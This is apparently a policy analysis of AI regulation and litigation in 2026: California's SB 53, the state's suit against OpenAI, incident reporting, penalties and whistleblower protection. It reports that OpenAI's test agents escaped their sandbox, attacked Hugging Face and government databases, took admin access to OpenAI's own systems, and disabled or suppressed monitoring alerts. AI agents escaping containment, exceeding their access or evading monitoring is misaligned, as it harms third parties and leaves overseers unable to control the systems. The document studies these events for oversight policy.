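On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

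This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without requiring proof of deception or physical harm. It might not cover the model that posted to GitHub, or one that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching another company's data. The wording Engadget quotes also concerns monitoring, which helps the state only if the developer must then report what it finds. A monitoring duty would still close one gap, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and in July Hugging Face detected the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

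Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, grew more critical of the law over the summer. In July he told KQED that it was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Newsom should have chosen the original draft. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after eight Californian members of Congress wrote to him that the dangers behind it were "hypothetical". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the vetoed bill would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. Those measures might have helped in July, although a developer can use a kill switch on escaped agents only after noticing that they have escaped.

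On 4 September, Wiener also joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling on the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact and let third parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They said the pact should not replace government action. Even so, the legislators who wrote all three state laws were seeking a voluntary agreement within weeks of the attack.

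Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September directing state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to state law by 16 November. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the subjects included independent verifiers stationed inside AI companies, outside checks on safety frameworks, a kill switch, and a definition of critical safety incidents that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". The order did not itself change what developers must report, because a governor cannot change a definition set by statute through an executive order.

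The resulting report recommends broader incident reporting and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and requiring independent testing. These two changes would restore, in some form, two of the provisions that lawmakers cut from SB 53 in September 2025.

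Its most far-reaching proposal would let state officials order a developer to halt a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of humans losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. This power would depend heavily on incident reporting, since the state can't shut down an unreleased model that it doesn't know has escaped.

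None of this is law. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The costs of wider reporting

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a respectable argument that SB 53's narrowness lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The July attack weakens this argument, because it was a demonstrated risk and the law did not require a report. But the foundation also points out that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, which makes a broader definition hard to draft.

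Arnold and Llerena accept that terms such as "loss of control" are hard to define. They would base reporting on whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in a high-risk area such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. AI models often surprise their developers, so "unexpected" could cover many events, and an agency that received reports of them all might miss the important ones. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices California must make in implementing its law. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories by rule as it learns which events matter. New York's new office already has some of that power, but California's does not.

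A badly designed reporting duty could also lead companies to test less. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, with the usual safeguards off. A developer that never ran such an evaluation would have had no escape to report, but would have known less about its model. If reports bring bad publicity or legal trouble, a cautious company might run demanding tests less often or less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not skip a test to avoid reporting. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports.

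The reporting deadline also matters, because engineers trying to contain a runaway system should not have to spend the first two days writing to a state agency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report after the company has resolved the incident. They think many events, including ones like the July attack, could have a longer deadline. OpenAI went public a day after it traced that attack to its own models, but the detailed reports took another five weeks, which suggests that 48 hours is enough time for a notice but not for an explanation.

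Confidentiality is a harder trade-off. Reports may contain trade secrets or describe unfixed software flaws, and companies will be more forthcoming if they trust the state to protect that information. But outside researchers did much of the useful early analysis of the July attack, using what the companies had published. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, and even the copies that legislators and the governor see may have claimed trade secrets redacted, as CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies share more with the officials who can act on it, and warn other companies that have the same vulnerability.

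Voluntary disclosure penalises the companies that practise it. OpenAI published its agents' role in the attack, and California is now suing it. A rival that kept quiet about a similar escape would probably have avoided the scrutiny and the lawsuit.

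## What can older laws and the courts do?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under two laws that long predate AI, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisance. Neither law sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the July break-in can't fall short of one. But both laws are general, and what they require of a company that tests AI agents is uncertain until a judge decides. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any part of the case.

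Bonta had taken this position well before the break-in. In January 2025, he told companies in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories* that existing consumer protection, civil rights, competition and data privacy laws applied to developing AI as well as using it.

### The allegations

The state's case depends on what OpenAI knew. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new software flaws and might deceive people or cause damage to finish a task. It also alleges that the company left off the safeguards it puts on public models, tested in an exploitable sandbox, and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. The state argues that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable"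 and that talk of rogue AI distracts from a failure of supervision.

Besides Hugging Face, the complaint alleges unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It also alleges an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. IBTimes UK reports that the state alleges OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

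California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure counts incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

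If the figure is right, the state had already learned something from its investigation that the public didn't know. But the state says it got little else. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, dates one subpoena to 30 September. The state sued less than seven weeks later, which suggests it expected to learn more through a court's power to compel evidence.

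OpenAI told the Associated Press that since July it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. It also objected that the suit singles it out, which has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta had break-ins too. Being singled out isn't a defence to either claim, but OpenAI could use the other labs' failures to argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. Bonta may also act against other companies. He said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

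### Proving unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three.

To prove fraud here, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. This is easier than it may sound, because the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money by believing the statements. In them, OpenAI gave assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, which describes how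 it manages severe risks.

OpenAI could answer that it was describing its aims, that such general assurances are too vague to be false, or that they are protected speech. The California Supreme Court considered a similar free-speech argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), where an activist accused Nike of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations, made to keep customers, can be commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection. OpenAI's claims about its own testing look like claims of this kind.

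To decide whether a practice is "unfair," a court may weigh its harm against its usefulness, though California's courts have not settled on one test for consumer cases. Under the "unlawful" category, the state can treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition.

SB 53 could enter the case by that route. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, and NPR, the Associated Press and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mention no claim under SB 53. That is good evidence that the state has not brought a separate SB 53 claim, but the state could still be borrowing SB 53 to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully. The allegations would fit a claim that OpenAI broke its published framework much better than a claim that it failed to report the July attack. The reporting claim would be awkward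 because California has said the attack fell below the threshold.

Bonta also had a practical reason to prefer the older law. Unlike SB 53, it lets a judge order a company to change how it operates.

### Proving a public nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable and that the defendant created it or helped create it.

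The classic nuisance cases concern blocked roads and polluted rivers, but California's courts have extended the doctrine further than most. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three companies over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Their knowledge of the danger mattered a great deal, which may explain why Bonta's lawyers emphasize OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered hacking. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. That decision doesn't bind California judges, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite its reasoning.

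California may find it hardest to prove that the harm was public. Hugging Face is one company and can sue for its own losses, so the state argues that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer has to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. This is partly a claim about future risk, and a judge may want more evidence that the public has already been harmed. The other incidents matter because a pattern of intrusions into websites and government databases looks more like a public problem than a single weekend's events in July.

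The court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. OpenAI can argue that it was measuring its models' hacking ability to learn how dangerous they were, and that the public benefits from such tests. California's best reply is that it objects to the weak sandbox and poor monitoring, not to the testing itself. That reply is persuasive, but it leaves the judge to decide how secure a sandbox must be, with little technical consensus for guidance.

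An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the penalties or the surrender of profits that the state also seeks. A judge who ruled for California could require continuous monitoring, set conditions for dangerous tests or forbid a particular practice until OpenAI fixed it. Unless the state obtained a preliminary injunction, such an order would probably come only after years of litigation, by which time OpenAI may be testing very different systems.

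### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

If a person had broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, the obvious statute for prosecutors to use would have been the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Even the act's lesser offence of causing damage unintentionally requires intentional access. California's equivalent statute applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission.

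The agents may have behaved as if they intended to break in, but a prosecutor cannot charge software because it is not a legal person. A company can commit a crime, but generally only through the acts and state of mind of the people who work for it. OpenAI's staff had told the models to stay inside the test environment, so on the facts reported no employee meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. The staff may have been careless, perhaps very careless, but that does not amount to intending a break-in.

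A prosecutor could try to get around this by arguing that people at the company deliberately avoided confirming a fact, which American criminal law sometimes treats as knowing it. A company that had seen its agents escape many times would find it harder to claim surprise at the next escape. If California's allegation of 80 losses of control is true, each later incident strengthens that argument. But the prosecutor would still have to show what particular people knew about a particular test, and expecting that some agents might escape is different from intending any given intrusion.

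Civil law has less trouble with the question of intent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Negligence similarly depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so the agents' state of mind doesn't matter. This helps explain Bonta's choice of claims. If the state relied on a hacking statute to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, it would again have to meet the intent requirement, but the claims about misleading statements and unfair practices avoid it.

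### Suits by other states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that it filed on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraud and one for public nuisance. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

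Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If it succeeds, executives at other developers will have a reason to worry about safety beyond the risk of corporate fines.

At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press, alleging that it hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases concern a product on sale to the public, so they resemble ordinary consumer litigation much more than California's suit does. They could change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers without affecting how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

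Other attorneys general did react to the July attack. A coalition led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office said the company's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk to the coalition's states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the coalition thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The attorneys general of Iowa, Pennsylvania and Florida are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so this pressure comes from both parties.

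### Suits by users and victims

Private plaintiffs have mostly relied on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to do so. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and unfair competition. Strict liability traditionally applies to products and not to services or ideas, so the strict liability claims depend largely on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

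Suing is harder for people whom a ChatGPT user has harmed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She says OpenAI called her notice of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no follow-up action. British Columbia's suit over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge raises the similar issue of whether OpenAI should have reported the shooter.

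The law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known American exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. An AI company has no comparable professional relationship with its users, but it may be able to read their conversations and close their accounts. If courts extended the duty to AI companies, they would probably watch users more closely and report more of them to the police. Users would have less privacy, and most of the people reported would never have hurt anyone.

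Defamation plaintiffs have had less success in the United States. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the host could not show that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. Under this judgment, a developer benefits from posting warnings whether or not its model becomes more accurate. In Germany, the regional court in Hamburg took a stricter approach in September 2025, when it provisionally barred xAI from repeating a false statement by its Grok model about a campaign group's funding.

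Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits brought a more ambitious case a few days before California filed its own, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a report in the Russian trade publication Sostav. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them suspend further development, saying the companies cannot adequately control what they build. Private groups usually have to show a concrete injury of their own, and judges are reluctant to halt an entire industry to prevent a harm that hasn't happened, so California's narrower suit has a better chance of changing something.

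### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest known sum from a private case came from a copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the company for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, and that scanning print books the company had bought was also fair use. But he held that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 in damages for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so a trial over the pirated library could have ruined the company. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

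The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files. It gave the company no licence for future training and released only claims about past conduct. Anthropic can still train on books without their authors' consent if it obtains its copies legally, which gives other developers a reason to buy books rather than pirate them.

Copyright law changed Anthropic's behaviour before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company grew wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons and in 2024 began buying and scanning print copies in bulk, though it kept the pirated ones. This is unusually good evidence of deterrence, because the lawsuit made internal decisions public. The law worked here because the rule against piracy was clear and statute set damages for each book. A company deciding how much to spend on securing a sandbox has no clear rule to follow and no set damages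 to weigh against the expense.

### Free speech, causation and platform immunity

When sued over what a chatbot wrote, developers have argued that its output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Anne Conway, a trial judge in Florida, considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 she said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let product liability claims go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her preliminary view.

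Causation may protect developers better in the long run. A suicide or shooting involves another person's decision, and that person was often troubled before the conversations began. In the Raine case, OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death, saying that the teenager misused the chatbot and that it repeatedly urged him to seek help. A jury may have to decide how much a long series of conversations contributed, and may hear conflicting expert testimony.

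Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, has shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. It may not protect AI developers in the same way, because it covers information provided by "another" party and a chatbot composes its own answers. Developers can argue that a model merely rearranges material other people wrote, but that argument is weak when the model has invented something. Character Technologies did not base its motion to dismiss on Section 230.

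None of the three defences helps OpenAI much against California. Breaking into a server is conduct, so free speech could cover at most the company's statements about safety. Section 230 is largely irrelevant because no user posted anything. Causation is also simpler than in the chatbot cases, because OpenAI itself traced the attack to its test.

### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general have had their clearest effect on a frontier developer through charity law. They supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, the attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a say when it set out to restructure as a more conventional business. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported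 that they could complicate or even halt the plan.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* argues that California can protect the assets of a charity incorporated elsewhere, provided the charity built up those assets and does its main work in the state. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

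By then OpenAI had already given way on the main point, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Elon Musk was also suing to block the restructuring, so the change can't be credited to the officials alone. Still, OpenAI dropped an announced plan while the attorneys general had the power to obstruct it.

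Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, then used the review to press OpenAI about safety. In September 2025, after the deaths of ChatGPT users, they told the company that safety was "a non-negotiable priority", especially for children. OpenAI had announced parental controls that week. Bonta did not prescribe technical measures. "We leave it to them for the how," he told The San Francisco Standard.

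The two officials let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions, which Jennings set out in a public statement. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and can order it to halt even a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

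On paper, the committee can halt a release, a power that SB 53 gives to no one. But it is still part of OpenAI's own group, and halting a release does little about a test that goes wrong beforehand. The conditions had been in force for more than eight months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, points out that Bonta was investigating a company whose security commitments he had accepted in a binding agreement the year before.

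EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has long criticised the restructuring, wants Bonta to reopen that agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. In a press release, the coalition also asks him to examine whether the Foundation provides independent oversight. Bonta has named the Foundation as a defendant in the November suit, so he is seeking penalties from a charity whose assets he is supposed to protect. He has no comparable power over Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, because none of them began as a charity.

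## Can regulators detect violations and make them costly?

California's attorney general had leverage over OpenAI because charity law let him obstruct a restructuring the company wanted. Authorities rarely have such leverage over a developer, so they mostly rely on penalties. The American penalties look too small to deter a violation that brings a valuable model to market sooner. The European penalties are large enough to deter one if the European Commission is willing to impose them. As of mid-November 2026, there was no public report of any developer paying a fine under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

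### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that an authority detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

The probability of a penalty, p, is often lower than it seems because someone must notice the violation, an authority must pursue it, and the authority must win. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, then p is only 10%, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter the violation. Delay weakens the penalty further, since a company that litigates for four years before paying has the use of the money in the meantime.

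The penalty F can include legal fees, lost customers and court orders as well as the fine, and a company hoping to go public may fear the publicity more than the fine. The gain could be very large if the violation lets a company launch a model before its rivals, or close to zero if someone left a section out of a document.

In its suit against OpenAI, California also wants the company to surrender its profits from the alleged misconduct. But a company that expects to lose such profits only 10% of the time would still come out ahead on average if it lost nothing more. To make the misconduct unprofitable on average, the fine on top of the surrendered profit must be more than nine times the gain.

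### What the maximum penalties would cost OpenAI

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. This is an unaudited run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure reported in August was just over $40 billion. The higher figure works out to about $8 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
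|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | About 1 second |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 7.5 minutes |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For OpenAI, 3% of $70 billion would be $2.1 billion, but a fine in 2026 would be much smaller because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, and 3% of $20 billion is $600 million.

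To deter a violation, the expected fine must exceed the developer's gain from it, not its total revenue. Suppose OpenAI promised in its framework to have an outside laboratory test a model, then skipped the test and released the model a week early. If, for illustration, the model raised revenue by 5% and a quarter of the extra revenue were profit, OpenAI would take in about $67 million more that week and gain about $17 million. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would not deter this even if detection were certain. A $600 million European fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above roughly 3%.

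SB 53's penalty is better at deterring violations that gain a company little. Writing a complete transparency report might take a few weeks of staff time, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine is a good reason to write one. The law is therefore better suited to getting companies to publish documents than to making them keep expensive promises in those documents.

### Counting violations

Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can still add up to large sums, because California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't define a single violation. In 2020, a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants. The judge found 275,195 violations of the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, mostly by counting individual communications such as brochures and product instructions, and imposed $1,250 for each. In *People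 v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld most of the judgment but cut the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said in tens of thousands of conversations. If the judge had treated the whole campaign as one violation of each law, the maximum penalty would have been $5,000.

The same uncertainty affects the case against OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that the state has sued two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Their combined maximum penalty would be $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue, if the judge counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation. The maximum would rise to $5 billion if the judge instead counted each person who read a misleading safety assurance and the state proved that a million people had.

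The second total is unlikely. Few people read AI companies' safety policies, and the state would need evidence of how many did. A judge can also set a penalty below the maximum for each violation, based on its seriousness and the defendant's assets, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. But a company can't safely assume it would face only the first total, so the old law has some deterrent value beyond its headline penalty.

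SB 53 has a milder version of the problem. A developer that left four required risk ratings out of its reports on three models might have committed either three violations or twelve. Even the penalty for twelve would be at most $12 million, which OpenAI would earn in about an hour and a half.

### How violations come to light

An authority first has to know which companies a law covers. This is hard because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed California's computing threshold by 26 January 2026, and of the two, only OpenAI was also known to be a "large" developer.

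After that, most information comes from the developers. Self-reporting works reasonably well if a company wants to comply and knows what happened, but developers don't always know. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

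Victims can fill some of the gap, as Hugging Face did in July. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its allies cite a Reuters report that the company did not notice the attack for a week. They also complain that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was actually isolated. But if a developer skips a risk assessment and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company has suffered a loss that would lead them to investigate.

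Outside researchers can more easily catch paperwork violations, because they can compare a company's framework with the reports it publishes. But they can't see the confidential summaries or the redacted passages, so they are more likely to notice a missing assessment than a false one.

Professional evaluators see more, because developers give them access to models before release. But the developer is also their client. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that lawmakers cut protections for evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from warning a regulator about a danger the developer has chosen to ignore. Illinois will require independent audits, but not until 2028.

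### Employees who report their employer

Employees are probably the best source on deliberate violations, since they can see both what a company promises and what it does. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a suspected violation of law, including SB 53, to a government agency. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An engineer who thinks the company has misled the public about its framework can therefore report it even if they don't work in a safety role.

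The second protection covers dangers that may not be illegal, but it applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made a report every month, and tell the board about reports every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI expects the definition of "covered employees" to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court could read it more narrowly.

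San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that early drafts protected far more people, covering any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 left out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry and do much of its safety testing. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower under the final law would need "a crystal ball" to predict how much damage a risk would cause.

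To be protected for raising a concern, a covered employee must connect it to harm on the scale of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this will deter people from speaking up, and contrasts it with a New York law that covers significant harm to even one person. SB 53 does protect concerns based on a reasonable belief about a future catastrophe, and it protects any employee who reports a violation, whether or not harm has followed. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the limit when it suggests that protection generally begins only after someone has been hurt.

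SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would not have covered an OpenAI engineer who had no safety role but worried before July that the company's sandbox was weak. To be protected, the engineer would have needed reason to believe that the weakness broke a law, perhaps because it contradicted OpenAI's public assurances. California is now making a similar argument in court, but few engineers would have been confident enough in it to risk their jobs.

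Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended a narrower definition. He said that people could use broad protections unfairly against companies, and that the developers had real concerns about trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is fair for disclosures to newspapers, but it is a weaker reason to leave out contractors who report in confidence to the attorney general, because the law already exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

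The state's fine for retaliation is also small, at most $10,000 per violation, and the Institute for Law & AI says it will not deter a company of this size. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The Institute says they could win damages and a court order, and that the law helps them by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* is less optimistic, criticising the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicting long, expensive litigation over the remedies.

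Neither remedy clearly covers equity, which is the most valuable thing many AI employees stand to lose. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their equity in the company unless they agreed not to criticise it. According to San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 protects salary and benefits but does not mention equity that a company takes back.

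### The authorities' capacity to investigate

The EU has the largest specialised team. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, including lawyers, economists, administrators and technical specialists. Only some of them work on frontier models, but a panel of independent scientists also advises the office.

Until August 2026 the office had to ask for access. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body that had tested Mythos directly. The Commission can now demand access, but there is still a shortage of people who can evaluate a frontier model.

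Comparable staff and budget figures for AI oversight in California and New York are hard to find. California's Office of Emergency Services spends most of its effort on disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The state attorney general's office has lawyers and can issue subpoenas, but it needs technical help to understand the material it obtains. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

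New York's office will work alongside Department of Financial Services staff who already examine banks and insurers. Their experience inspecting reluctant companies may prove as useful as technical knowledge. But the RAISE Act is not yet in force, so the office has no enforcement record.

All these authorities compete with the developers for staff, and a state office can rarely match the pay at Anthropic or OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues urge California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, but this may be difficult. According to the notes on their report's contributors, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

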